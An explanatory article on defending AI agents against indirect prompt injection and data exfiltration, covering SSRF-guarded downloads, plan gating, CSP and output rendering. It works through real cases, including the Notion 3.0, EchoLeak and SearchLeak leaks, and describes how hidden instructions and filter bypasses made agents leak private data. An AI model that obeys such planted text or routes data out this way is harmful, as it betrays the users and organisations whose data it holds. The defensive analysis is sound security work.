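# Sandboxing, SSRF protection and plan gating for AI agents that open links and handle attachments

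## How an injected instruction reaches a link or an attachment

Sandboxing, SSRF protection and plan gating are security controls for AI agents, which are programs that let a language model open web pages, read files and send messages. They limit the damage when something the model reads misleads it. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits the files, processes and network a program can reach. Server-side request forgery (SSRF) means making a server send a request to a destination the attacker can't reach directly, and SSRF protection is the set of checks against this. "Plan gating" refers to two unrelated controls, one over the steps of a task and one over account types.

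An agent is a language model connected to tools. The model only produces text, but some of that text takes the form of tool calls, structured requests such as "fetch this page" or "send this file", which software around the model carries out. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) breaks this cycle into six steps. The agent receives the developer's standing instructions and the user's request. It may look up reference material, and it may reason about what to do next. The model then emits a tool call, the software executes it, and the result goes back into the context, the text the model works from. Then the cycle repeats.

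That returned result can contain an injected instruction, which is text in a page, email or file that the model follows although the user never gave it as an order. An agent holds the developer's rules, the user's request and the contents of whatever PDF it has just opened in one context, with only textual markers between them, whereas a conventional program has separate inputs for separate kinds of material. If the PDF contains a sentence phrased as an order, the model may follow it. Security researchers call the technique indirect prompt injection because the attacker never talks to the agent and only has to write something that it will later read.

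### Why the model cannot reliably tell orders from text

The software developer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection". In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), he explains that he named it after SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks the comparison is dangerous. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), he argues that SQL injection can be properly fixed because parameterised queries pass the user's input to the database in a form that it can never interpret as a command. A language model has no equivalent. It predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the tokens so far, and an order and a quoted order are both just tokens. He thinks prompt injection may never be completely fixed.

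This failure can happen without an attacker. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) simulated an email client using Phi-3-medium, a small Microsoft model. They told the model to summarise emails and never to act on requests inside them. When a friendly email about a team-building event asked for confirmation of receipt, the model sent one.

They also built a way to measure the problem. Take a task *s*, some data *d* and a small extra task *x*, the probe, for instance a question about what one calls a group of crows. Run the model once with the probe among the instructions and once with the probe inside the data. Each probe has a witness word, here "murder", which would hardly ever appear unless the model had answered the question. The score is then:

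separation = (cases where the witness appears with *x* as instruction but not with *x* as data) ÷ (all cases where it appears with *x* as instruction)

A model that never acts on its data scores 1 for separation, and a model that treats instructions and data alike scores close to 0. None of the models tested achieved high separation across 9,160 test items. Careful prompting and fine-tuning either helped little or made the models less useful.

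Those were 2024 models, and researchers have since tried to build the distinction between instructions and data into the model itself. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) rotate the numerical representation of every data token, so that the same word is represented differently depending on whether it arrived as instruction or as data. They report much better separation with no loss of performance, and more resistance on injection benchmarks. This is progress, but the model still has to learn to treat the two differently, and nothing outside the model enforces the rule. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) makes a similar objection to delimiters and role labels, which it describes as good engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

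Measured success rates for attacks on current systems vary widely. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Attacks succeeded against all 13, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could read the preceding conversation and knew the exact action they had to trigger, which is more than a real attacker would usually know, so the organisers treat the results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, reports that attacks succeeded in 19.6% of runs on average, with 26.3% for GPT-5 and 8.4% for the smaller GPT-5-Nano. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) reports no successes in 140 multi-step browser attacks on Claude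 Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In August 2026 Anthropic published a commissioned test in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against its newest models in the coding tool Claude Code. Willison would love to believe that result but wants independent confirmation.

Some recent models resist most of the attacks that testers try. Schneier (2025) wrote in *Abusing Notion's AI Agent for Data Theft* that "we have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks". That now seems too bleak as a description of how often attacks succeed, but it still seems worth taking seriously as a statement about guarantees. A success rate covers only the attacks that somebody tried, and an attacker can rewrite a failed attack and try again. At a 0.5% success rate, two hundred attempts produce one success on average.

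### What a web address gives away

Exfiltration is the transfer of private data to someone who should not have it, and the simplest way to do it is through a web address. In the harmless address `library.example/search?q=tide+tables`, the part before the first slash names the server, and everything after it is text sent to that server. The server receives the search term "tide tables" and probably logs it. If a customer's name replaces "tide tables", the server's owner gets the name, even if the page does not exist or nobody looks at the reply.

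OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) adds that an application can make such a request in the background when it loads an embedded image or previews a link, and the user may never notice. A tool that opens pages can therefore send data, even though it looks read-only.

A control only works on requests that pass through it, so it matters where a request starts. Often the user supplies a link or an attachment's address, and the provider's server downloads the content. That server may be inside a private network, where a bad address can expose internal services as well as leak data. SSRF checks on the destination belong at this step.

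A client, such as the user's browser, can also make the request. If the model's answer contains an image, the browser fetches it while drawing the page. When the browser contacts the outside site directly, a check on the provider's download server cannot stop the request. Sandboxed rendering addresses this by displaying model output so that it cannot load outside resources or run code freely. A Content Security Policy (CSP), a rule sent with a web page that limits where the browser may load content from, can enforce part of this.

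Finally, the agent may write a program and run it in a sandbox, and the program may open its own network connection. Isolating the program's files does not stop it from sending them out, so the operator needs egress control, which restricts the outbound connections a program can make. This is usually done with an allowlist, which permits connections to listed destinations and refuses all others.

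### The Notion 3.0 demonstration

Notion is a workspace application where companies keep documents and databases. Version 3.0, released in September 2025, added agents that could carry out tasks on their own. A day later, Abi Raghuram of the security firm CodeIntegrity showed how to make one leak a client list. The Decoder's *Notion AI agents get security update after potential data leak* (2025) and Willison's *The Hidden Risk in Notion 3.0 AI Agents* describe the attack.

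The attack used a PDF that looked like a customer feedback report but also contained an instruction in white text on a white background, which the model could read but a person could not see. The instruction was phrased as a routine internal work task. When the user uploaded the file and asked for a summary, the agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, read the hidden instruction and followed it. It opened the client list in the workspace and joined company names and revenue figures into one string. It then appended the string to an address on a server that the researchers controlled and passed that address to Notion's web search tool, which accepted full addresses as well as search terms. The tool's request delivered the data to the researchers' log.

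No step in this chain violated a permission. The user had the right to read the client list, the agent worked for the user, and web search was a normal feature. According to The Decoder, CodeIntegrity concluded that role-based access control, which grants rights according to a person's job, isn't enough for such agents.

Notion responded within days. According to The Decoder, it extended its detection of injected text to more patterns, including text hidden in attachments. It also began to require the user's approval before an agent opens a suspicious or model-generated link, and gave administrators central control over links and a switch to turn off web access. Willison had suggested a blunter short-term fix, a search tool that no longer accepts addresses, but the announced changes do not include this. Notion's *Custom Agents security features* now describes a more exact rule for Custom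 Agents, which a team configures and shares. If such an agent generates an address that was not in the original prompt, it pauses and asks. If that rule had applied to the agent in the demonstration, the agent would have paused before the search tool sent anything.

The detection upgrade is the weakest of these measures because it depends on recognising hostile text in advance. In *How we built security into Custom Agents*, Keenan and Brackett of Notion call prompt injection unsolved and say that the design does not assume the company will catch every case. Custom Agents therefore start without access to most resources. This follows the principle of least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its current task needs.

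Approval prompts can also fail if the action happens before the user answers, as it did at Notion three months after the September leak. PromptArmor's *Notion AI* (2026) describes a CV whose hidden text led the assistant to insert an image into a hiring tracker, with the tracker's contents in the image's address. Notion showed a warning and asked the user whether to trust the site, but it had already saved the edit, and the user's browser had already requested the image. The September leak had used a search tool, while this one used the browser and a different control was missing. The bug-bounty service that screened the first report, filed in December 2025, closed it as not applicable. Notion put a fix for the document edits into production on the night of 7 January 2026, the day PromptArmor published. PromptArmor had also found that images in drafts written by the Notion Mail assistant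 could leak data, and its timeline records no separate fix for that.

### The confused deputy and the lethal trifecta

The Notion agent has a much older kind of fault. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler (a program that turns source code into runnable code) on a commercial time-sharing system. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

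Hardy argues that the compiler acted with authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's rights, and could not specify which one it was using for a given write. His solution was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and carries the permission to use it. To have the compiler write to the billing file, the user would have had to supply a capability for that file, which the user did not have.

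In Notion's case the agent was the deputy. It held the user's right to read the client list, and whoever wrote the PDF used that right by including a sentence of instructions. Hardy's solution doesn't fit this case well, because the user really had authorised the agent to read the workspace. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" for this reason and wants designers to focus on safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do. He cites a simple rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. Under this rule, the agent would have lost access to the client list once it opened the stranger's PDF. The rule is attractive, but it would also prevent plenty of honest work, such as comparing a stranger's CV with a private hiring tracker.

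Willison's own name for the dangerous arrangement is the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all of them can be turned into a channel from the first to the last. (The Decoder attributes a different trio to CodeIntegrity, namely agents, tool access and long-term memory. Willison's is the more useful one, because it identifies what to take away.)

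Designers usually remove or restrict external communication. Private data is the reason most people connect an agent to their accounts, and an agent could not browse the web or read incoming mail without taking in untrusted content. Willison observed in 2025 that vendors had promptly fixed almost all the reported cases, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. A year later he still considered external communication "by far the easiest leg to restrict" without making the system much less useful. Ordinary code can also enforce the restriction by comparing a destination with a list, which gives the same answer every time, however persuasive the text in the PDF was.

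This approach protects only secrets. In one scenario from the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, an email assistant marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of the summary. The user misses the deadline even though no data is sent out. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) covers such cases with a broader scheme, in which an attacker needs a source (a way to influence the system) and a sink (a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context). Sending data out is one sink, but deleting, buying and editing are also sinks and need their own limits.

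### Two controls with the name plan gating

Task-plan gating allows only actions that belong to a plan fixed before the agent reads untrusted content. For the Notion user's request, the plan would have been to open the report and write a summary. A web search containing client names is not in that plan, so the surrounding software refuses the call even if text in the PDF has led the model to attempt it. Gating is harder to apply to tasks whose next step depends on what the file contains. Wang and colleagues call these context-dependent tasks and argue that existing benchmarks mostly leave them out, which makes defences that simply isolate the agent from what it reads look more effective than they are.

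Subscription-plan gating means making a capability or a protection available only to certain account types, workspaces or roles. Notion's switch for web search works at the workspace level: an administrator can use it to stop every agent in the workspace from searching the web, even for legitimate tasks. Some gates are unrelated to security. Anthropic first offered its desktop agent Claude Cowork only to subscribers on its Max plan, at $100 or $200 a month, and Willison noted a few days later that the $20 Pro plan had it too. A user's exposure can therefore change when they upgrade, even if the task and files stay the same.

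## Server-side fetching: the Pydantic AI attachment flaw and guarded downloads

In February 2026 the maintainers of Pydantic AI, an open-source Python framework for building agents, published security advisory GHSA-2jrp-274c-jhv3. The flaw let a chat message name an internal address as its file attachment, and the server would download the contents. The sender chose the address and ordinary code fetched it, so the attack worked without an injected instruction or a mistake by the model.

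OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2980* (2026) reproduces the advisory's text. Its July date is when a second database imported the entry; NVD's *CVE-2026-25580 Detail* (2026), the US government's record of the same flaw, dates from 6 February. The helper function `download_item()` fetched an address without checking that it led to the public internet. Many chat interfaces send the whole conversation back to the server with each new message, and an application was vulnerable if it accepted such a history from outside users. The flaw affected Pydantic AI's own web chat (`Agent.to_web` and the command `clai web`), its adapters for two interface protocols (`VercelAIAdapter`, and `AGUIAdapter` or `Agent.to_ag_ui`), and any custom interface that took message history or file addresses from users. Applications that only used addresses chosen by their developers were not affected.

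How much an attacker could make the server fetch also depended on which company's model the application used. With Google's models, the server downloaded almost every kind of linked file; with OpenAI's, audio and documents; and with Anthropic's, only plain-text documents.

The advisory rates the flaw 8.6 out of 10. An attacker needed no account and no action by another user to read confidential data. According to the rating, the attacker could not change anything. MITRE's *CVE-2026-25580* includes a 9 February assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which records no known exploitation but classes the attack as automatable. Versions 0.0.26 through 1.55.0 have the flaw, and 1.56.0 fixes it.

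### What an internal request can reach

Firewalls usually stop outsiders from contacting a company's internal systems but let the company's own servers through. SSRF exploits that difference. It is another confused deputy attack, but here the attacker uses the server's position on the network.

An attacker can target the server itself through the loopback address `127.0.0.1`, also called `localhost`. Databases and administration pages often accept connections there without a password, because their developers assumed that only programs on the same machine could connect. The attacker can also target private address ranges, such as those beginning with `10.` or `192.168.`, where a company keeps its internal services. The attacker doesn't need to know in advance which machines and ports exist, because repeated requests can reveal them.

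The most valuable target is often the cloud metadata service. A virtual machine on AWS, Google Cloud or Azure can query this service at `169.254.169.254` for information about itself, and the reply can include temporary credentials for the machine's cloud account. Anyone who obtains those credentials can call the cloud provider's APIs with the machine's rights.

An attacker may have trouble seeing the reply to such a request in an ordinary web application. The reply is easier to get from an agent, because its software may put the downloaded content into the model's context, where the attacker can ask about it. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3535* describes this happening in PraisonAI, another agent framework, and recommends checking every resolved address before the fetch.

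SSRF is much older than agents. UnveilTech's *SSRF defense in depth* lists the 2019 Capital One breach, which led to a $190 million settlement, among incidents rooted in SSRF. According to Palo Alto Networks' *What Is Server Side Request Forgery?*, the software security foundation OWASP ranks SSRF seventh on its list of API security risks.

AWS has since changed the metadata service. Under version 2, a program must first request a token with a PUT request (normally used for uploading) and then send the token in a header. A function that only downloads files can do neither, so it gets no credentials. Version 1 answers any plain request, so the Pydantic AI advisory names it as the target on AWS. SANS, a security training organisation, found version 1 still running by default on most AWS marketplace images, though Amazon Linux 2023 had moved towards enforcing version 2. Requiring version 2 adds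 a second barrier with little effort, but it doesn't protect the database on `localhost`.

### The guarded fetch as an algorithm

A guarded fetch is a download function that checks where it is about to connect. The full sequence looks like this:

1. Parse the address with a standard parser and refuse it if it contains no host name. Use that one parsed result throughout, so that the checking code and the connecting code cannot read a malformed address differently.
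2. Allow only the schemes `https` and, if the application needs it, `http`. Other schemes can point to local files or to services that use different protocols.
3. Resolve the host name through DNS, the system that translates names into numerical IP addresses, and refuse the request if the lookup fails. A check on spelling alone would accept a public-looking name that points to `10.0.0.5`.
4. Classify every address that comes back, IPv6 as well as IPv4, and refuse the request if any of them is loopback, private, link-local (the range that contains the metadata address) or otherwise reserved. Checking only one address leaves the connection free to use another.
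5. Connect to an address that has just passed, with no second lookup. This prevents DNS rebinding, in which a name resolves to a public address for the check and to an internal one for the connection.
6. Turn off automatic redirects. When a reply redirects to another address, start again at the top with that address, up to a fixed number of times. Otherwise a harmless public page could forward the server to an internal one.
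7. Limit the time and the number of bytes, and accept only the file types that the task needs. The limits keep an endless download from exhausting the server, and the type check catches some cases where a supposed image turns out to be the output of an internal service.
8. Send no inherited credentials, such as cookies or API keys, unless the developer configured that exact destination to receive them. Otherwise the server may give its keys to whoever owns the address.

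Glama, a directory of agent tools, hosts a copy of the code that Pydantic AI added to fix the flaw. The code follows most of this sequence. It accepts `http` and `https`, checks every resolved address, connects to the first, and follows at most ten redirects with a 30-second timeout. The download function has no size limit. Warlock.js' *Outbound policy (SSRF guard)* documents tighter defaults in another agent framework: `https` only, five redirects, ten seconds and 5 MiB. That framework refuses a file whose declared length is too large, and counts the bytes as they arrive because the declared length may be false.

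Connecting to an IP address instead of a hostname complicates `https`, because a site's certificate proves ownership of the hostname. Pydantic AI's code therefore connects to the checked address but still passes the original hostname to the encryption layer, which compares it with the certificate. If a programmer turned off that comparison to make the connection work, an attacker who intercepted the connection could impersonate the site.

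Suppose a user attaches `https://files.example/report.pdf`. The scheme is allowed, and DNS returns one address, `203.0.113.10` (a documentation address standing in for a public one). The server connects to that address, checks the certificate for `files.example`, and sends no cookies or keys. The reply is a redirect to `https://cdn.example/report.pdf`. Before following it, the server parses the new URL, accepts the scheme, and looks up `cdn.example`. DNS returns both `203.0.113.20` and `10.0.0.5`. The second address is private, so the server refuses the whole download without contacting either machine. If DNS had returned only `203.0.113.20`, the server would have connected, read up to the size limit, confirmed that the file was a PDF, and passed it to the model.

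### Rebinding and disguised addresses

DNS rebinding deserves more attention than the other steps because the natural way to write a guard doesn't prevent it. The guard looks up the URL's hostname, approves the resulting IP address, and passes the original URL to an ordinary download function, which looks up the hostname again. An attacker who runs the domain's DNS server can mark each answer as expiring immediately and return a different IP address for the second lookup.

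PyPI's *ssrfguard*, the page for a small Python library written to close this gap, lists seven projects that had the bug in 2026, including crewAI and AutoGPT. The count is probably a little high, because it includes Pydantic AI, whose old code had no check to bypass and whose new code connects to the address it checked. The gap is still common, though. In LM Studio's *src / util / urlGuard.ts*, part of a web tool published through LM Studio, a source comment describes it as still open. Warlock.js claims to catch rebinding, but as documented, its guard resolves the name, checks the answers and then by default uses the runtime's ordinary fetch function, which looks the name up again. This catches a name that always points to an internal address, but would miss one that changes between the two lookups.

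Even the workaround in the Pydantic AI advisory, meant for people who can't upgrade, has this problem. The suggested filter looks up each host name and drops attachments that resolve to internal addresses, but the old download function then looks up the name again. The filter's lookup also returns only one IPv4 address. The filter is better than nothing for a few days, but upgrading is the proper fix.

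That upgrade also had a weakness in how it recognised addresses. Developers who need files from their own network can set an option called `allow-local`, which switches off the block on private addresses. According to the advisory, metadata addresses would stay blocked even then. But the repaired code checked for them by comparing the address as text with a list of three. IPv6 has several ways of wrapping an IPv4 address inside a longer one, and some networks deliver the wrapped form to the same machine. A wrapped metadata address didn't match the list, so the request went through.

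OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2978* (2026) records the correction in version 1.99.0, which unwraps the common forms before checking them. GitLab's *CVE-2026-48782* (2026) describes forms that this correction missed, which versions 1.102.0 and 2.0.0-b.3 handle. Neither gap reopened the original attack. Exploiting either gap required a developer to have set `allow-local` on an address that an outsider could influence, which the bundled chat interfaces never do. The later gap also required a network that routes the unusual forms, which a standard cloud machine's network does not. Both advisories rate the problem 6.8.

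Still, it took three releases to block a handful of known addresses reliably, which is an argument for an allowlist where one is possible. If a tool only needs files from two hosts, a disguised internal address fails because it isn't on the list. Warlock.js has a setting for this, and according to the ssrfguard page, an allowlist is that library's strongest control. An agent that opens any link a user pastes can't use an allowlist, so it depends on classifying addresses correctly.

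### Guarded downloads in Vercel's AI SDK

The AI SDK is Vercel's library for building AI applications in TypeScript and JavaScript. Vercel needed several attempts to secure its handling of redirects. According to the security company Aikido, the download helper in the SDK's utility package, *@ai-sdk/provider-utils*, fetched any address without checks until version 4.0.20. The package's changelog shows that this version added checks on the address and on redirect targets.

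Snyk's *Server-side Request Forgery (SSRF) Affecting ai package, versions* (2026) explains that the code let the runtime follow redirects automatically and checked the final address only afterwards. The application then discarded the reply, so the attacker never saw it, but the internal service had already received the request. Some services act on a request alone, for instance by restarting something, so severity ratings that treat SSRF as purely read-only deserve some scepticism. Tenable's *CVE-2026-8768* (2026) gives the flaw scores of 7.3 and 6.9 under different versions of the scoring system.

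Snyk's May 2026 entry listed no fixed version. Later source code, shown in Socket's *@ai-sdk/provider-utils*, contains a fix: a function that follows redirects manually and validates each address before requesting it. AI SDK's current documentation, *Secure URL Fetching*, describes the same behaviour.

According to the same documentation, the default checks recognise internal IP addresses written out as numbers but do not resolve host names. In the worked example, `cdn.example` looks like a public name, so the default check would accept the redirect and the runtime might connect to `10.0.0.5`. Developers can install an optional package, `guarded-fetch`, which checks every IPv4 and IPv6 address that DNS returns and opens the connection with those same results. The package seems to be optional because it needs a recent version of Node.js, a program for running JavaScript on servers, while the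 SDK also runs on platforms that the package does not support.

After installing it, the developer also has to attach it in the right places. A model provider's `fetch` setting covers requests made by that provider's code, but files that the SDK itself downloads for a prompt go through a separate setting. Guarding only the provider leaves open the path exposed by the Pydantic AI flaw. When the SDK passes a link straight to the model provider, the provider's servers fetch it and no local setting applies.

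The SDK is stricter about login discovery for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking models to tools. When an application connects to a remote tool server through MCP, it may have to discover where to log in. On servers, the SDK blocks untrusted addresses during this discovery unless the developer has supplied a fetch function that checks DNS at connection time. This seems like the better default, since a developer who never reads the security page gets an error instead of being unprotected without knowing it, though some applications break until someone configures them.

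The SDK handles credentials more thoroughly than many guards do. If a redirect leads to a different origin (a different combination of scheme, host and port), the SDK drops everything the caller attached except the header naming the software, and it never restores the rest on later redirects. A newer function, `fetchUntrustedUrl`, also withholds credentials from the initial request unless the destination matches an origin the developer configured. An older helper still forwards them on that first request, so existing code that calls it doesn't gain this protection until someone changes the call.

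Size limits also came late. NewReleases' *github vercel/ai ai@6.0.84* reproduces the release note for a default limit of 2 GiB per download. Before that, a large enough file could exhaust the server's memory and crash it. The default is generous for a chat attachment, and a few simultaneous downloads of that size could still overwhelm a small server. The documentation's example sets the limit at 20 MiB. GitLab's *CVE-2026-8769* (2026) concerns other functions in the same package, which read replies without a shared limit. Versions 3.0.28, 4.0.33 and 5.0.1 fix those functions.

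### Enforcing the rule at the network

These checks work only if the code calls them. The SDK's guard was sound, but one function in the SDK's component for Prodia, a video-generation service, bypassed it by fetching user-supplied image addresses with plain `fetch()`. An attacker could have made the server retrieve internal data and upload it to Prodia. NewReleases' *github vercel/ai @ai-sdk/prodia@1.0.32* records the fix.

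AI SDK's documentation therefore calls network egress controls the broadest protection. The operator configures a firewall, an outbound proxy or a container's network rules to block the application's connections to private, link-local and metadata addresses over both IPv4 and IPv6, except for the internal services it needs. Those rules apply to every library in the application, including any added later. They also apply if an attacker takes over the program, whereas the attacker's code can skip a checking function. A web application firewall can't replace these controls because it filters incoming requests.

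The network rule also misses some requests. Loopback traffic never leaves the machine, so a firewall at the edge of the network can't stop it. If the application uses an internal database, the firewall has to allow that connection, and it usually can't tell a normal query from a request that an attacker caused. The download function can, because its requests are for attachments supplied by strangers. It can also return an error that identifies what it refused, which helps when the cause is a bug rather than an attack.

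The layers can interfere with each other. If all traffic goes through an outbound proxy, the proxy performs the name lookup, and the application can no longer guarantee which address the connection reaches. The ssrfguard library does not use a proxy for this reason. An operator who uses one has to make sure the proxy checks the resolved address.

### Requests that pass every check

A guarded fetch only covers downloads by web address. NVD's *CVE-2026-54249 Detail* describes how a Pydantic AI message history could instead use an identifier to refer to a file already stored with the model provider or in cloud storage. The framework forwarded the reference without validating it, and the provider opened the file with the server's credentials instead of the user's. An attacker who knew or guessed an identifier could read files belonging to the application or to its other customers. Hardy's compiler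 had the same problem with its billing file, because it applied its own authority to a file name the user supplied. The flaw affects versions 1.65.0 to 1.105.0 and the first five betas of 2.0, and is fixed in 1.106.0 and 2.0.0b6. Operators who upgraded only to 1.102.0 for its better address checks are still exposed.

SSRF protection isn't meant to stop data from being sent to a public server, so this larger limit has no patch. The server that received the client list in the Notion demonstration was on the public internet. Its URL could use `https`, always resolve to the same public IP address, redirect nowhere and return a tiny page. The client names would still arrive, even if the fetching server withheld every cookie and key. Having somebody else's server do the fetching, as Bing's did in the SearchLeak case, doesn't prevent the leak either.

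Blocking internal addresses protects the systems behind the server from hostile URLs, but it doesn't stop the agent from leaking data it has already read. That requires limiting which public addresses the agent may contact and what the URLs may contain, which a guarded fetch doesn't do unless the developer adds an allowlist.

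## Rendering model output: EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ForcedLeak

A guarded fetch doesn't cover requests that the user's browser makes while displaying an answer, so an application needs separate controls on how it shows model output.

Most chat interfaces have the model write in Markdown, a plain-text notation for formatting, links and images. The interface converts the Markdown into HTML, which the browser displays. A link does nothing until somebody clicks it, but the browser requests an image as soon as the answer appears, and the request includes any private data in the image's address.

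Messaging applications such as Slack and Telegram also fetch the page behind a link to show its title and a thumbnail, whether a person or an agent posted it. Mail and chat programs load the images in messages too, which became a problem for Microsoft's Copilot Cowork.

### Defences between the model and the browser

The simplest defence is to remove links and images before the answer appears. Microsoft's *Control image rendering and embedded URLs* describes a setting that does this in Copilot Studio, a tool for building custom agents. An administrator can block all images and clickable links in the agents' answers, and the user sees a short notice about the organisation's policy instead. The browser then has no address to request, but the agent can't link to its sources or show a picture.

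Many products therefore filter selectively. *Untrusted URL monitoring*, from the workplace search company Glean, describes a filter that flags or removes any link it can't trace to a trusted source. This includes links the model invented and links it copied from a document an attacker could have written. A selective filter only works if it recognises every way of writing a link.

An application can also put generated content in a frame, which is a separate page inside the main page. HTML's `sandbox` attribute makes the browser treat the framed page as a different site, so code in the frame can't read the main page or its cookies. It also blocks scripts and forms unless the developer allows them. The attribute is useful when an agent writes interactive charts or small applications, because an attacker may have influenced the code. It does little against a leak through an image, because a sandboxed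 frame still loads images. A frame with its own web address also doesn't inherit the main page's CSP, so it needs its own. In *EchoLeak*, a case study of the Copilot flaw described below, Reddy and Gujral (2025) recommend forbidding scripts and frames in model output. That works for text answers but rules out interactive charts.

The CSP is the control that stops the image. It has separate directives for separate kinds of content, such as `img-src` for images and `script-src` for scripts. Suppose a chat page arrives with this policy:

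`img-src 'self' https://images.example`

The browser will load images from the page's own site and from `images.example`. If the model's answer contains an image at `collector.example`, the browser refuses to request it, so that server's operator receives nothing. If `images.example` redirects to `collector.example`, the browser checks the new address against the policy and blocks it too. Text in the answer can't loosen the policy, because any policy added inside the page can only add restrictions. But `img-src` doesn't apply when a user clicks a link, so an application with a strict CSP still has to deal with links.

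Applications that need to show images from anywhere on the web can fetch them through an image proxy, a server of their own, and list only that proxy in the CSP. This hides the user's IP address from outside sites, but a proxy that fetches any URL it receives will also send out any private data in that URL.

Reddy and Gujral therefore include a signed proxy with an expiry time in their list of defences. In such a scheme, the application computes a signature from the image's address and a secret key, and the proxy refuses any request without a valid signature. The model doesn't have the key, so it can't sign an address it has just composed. The scheme gives no protection if the application automatically signs every image address in the model's answer, so the application should sign only the addresses of images it had reason to trust before the model wrote anything.

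### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using an employee's email, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, found that an outsider could extract this material by sending the employee one email. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is the researchers' own account.

"Zero-click" means the victim didn't have to open the email or click on anything, but the attack still required the victim to ask Copilot a question later and Copilot's search to retrieve the email as relevant. The researchers made retrieval more likely by writing a long email that covered many ordinary workplace topics. Microsoft had a classifier, a link filter and a CSP in place, and the attack got past each for a different reason.

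The classifier was supposed to catch injected instructions before they reached the model. The researchers wrote theirs as a request to the employee and never mentioned AI or Copilot, so the classifier had little to distinguish the email from the many legitimate work emails that ask the reader to do something. Ravia adds that good training data for such classifiers is scarce. The email also included an instruction not to refer to it, so Copilot didn't name it as a source, and the employee had no obvious reason to suspect it.

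The link filter was meant to remove outside links from Copilot's answers. Markdown lets a writer put a link's address beside its text or on a separate line, like a footnote. The filter missed links and images written the second way, but the component that displayed the answer still rendered them. A link filter could avoid this mismatch by working on the finished HTML, where both styles have become the same kind of element.

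At this point the researchers could make Copilot produce an image with private data in its address, but the browser refused to contact their server because it was not on the CSP's list of permitted sources. Ravia prints the full list. Without duplicates, it has 29 entries, and 11 of them permit every subdomain of some Microsoft domain. The researchers then looked for a permitted service that would make the outside request for them.

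The researchers found a function in SharePoint, Microsoft's service for internal company sites, that fetched outside content for embedding in a page. To use it, they would have needed the victim to accept an invitation to a SharePoint site they controlled. Teams, Microsoft's chat application, had a similar function without that requirement. The final attack made Copilot output an image with a Teams address that contained both the address of the researchers' server and the private data. Because Teams was a permitted host, the browser sent the request. The Teams server then fetched the inner address, and the data arrived in the researchers' log.

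The classifier and the link filter failed and let a hostile image into the answer, but the browser could send data out without the user clicking a link only because the Teams service was permitted. Reddy and Gujral classify the Teams step as SSRF, but the usual SSRF checks would not have stopped it, because the destination was an ordinary public server.

Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, gives the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 (*CVE-2025-32711*, 2025). According to Reddy and Gujral's timeline, Microsoft had begun repairs by April 2025 and deployed the fix on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June. Microsoft told the researchers that the flaw had affected no customers, and a CISA assessment from 14 June lists exploitation as "none" (reproduced in the vulnerability database GCVE, 2025).

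Ravia thinks the root of the problem lies earlier in the chain, where an email from outside the company can direct the model to data from inside it. He compares the email to a program with few rights that uses a more privileged program to read restricted files, which is Hardy's confused deputy problem. Reddy and Gujral propose that Copilot answer from internal sources by default and include outside email only if the user explicitly asks for it. This would have prevented EchoLeak in many conversations. But some ordinary questions require both kinds of material, such as how a customer's latest email affects the project plan.

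The paper's own table of defences lists this rule as insufficient to stop the automatic leak, and lists a strict CSP and a signed proxy as defences that do stop it. The table is a reasoned estimate, since the paper includes no experiments. It still looks right about the CSP, provided that a "strict" CSP excludes services like the one in Teams.

### SearchLeak

The list that Ravia printed in 2025 also permitted every subdomain of `bing.com`. *SearchLeak* (2026), by the data security company Varonis, describes another leak that involved this entry. The flaw was in Copilot Enterprise Search, which searches an organisation's email, calendars and files.

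The attacker's instruction came in a link instead of an email. The search page accepted a query in its web address, and Copilot followed the query as an instruction as soon as the page opened. The victim only had to click the link once. According to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*, the link led to a genuine Microsoft domain, so security tools that judge a link by its domain were unlikely to flag it.

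Microsoft guarded against dangerous markup in answers by having Copilot wrap its output in a code block, which makes the browser show an image tag as text without loading the image. But Copilot added the wrapper only after the model had finished writing, while the page displayed the answer piece by piece as it arrived. The browser therefore sent the image request before Copilot turned the tag into harmless text. The Notion flaw that PromptArmor published in January 2026 had the same timing problem.

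Varonis recommends cleaning the output as it is displayed. If the answer is streamed, a filter may receive only half an image tag and fail to recognize it. The interface can hold back anything that might be the start of a tag until the rest arrives. It could also use a display component that can produce only certain elements, such as paragraphs, lists and bold text, so that an image can't appear even briefly. Reddy and Gujral also recommend a restricted subset of Markdown, but one version of their subset still includes plain images and would therefore depend on the CSP.

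The browser would only load images from permitted hosts, which included Bing, so the researchers used Bing's search-by-image function. Given the address of a picture, Bing's server fetches the picture to analyse it. Copilot's answer contained an image at a Bing address with the researchers' address inside it, and Bing's server sent a request to the researchers' address, as Teams had in EchoLeak.

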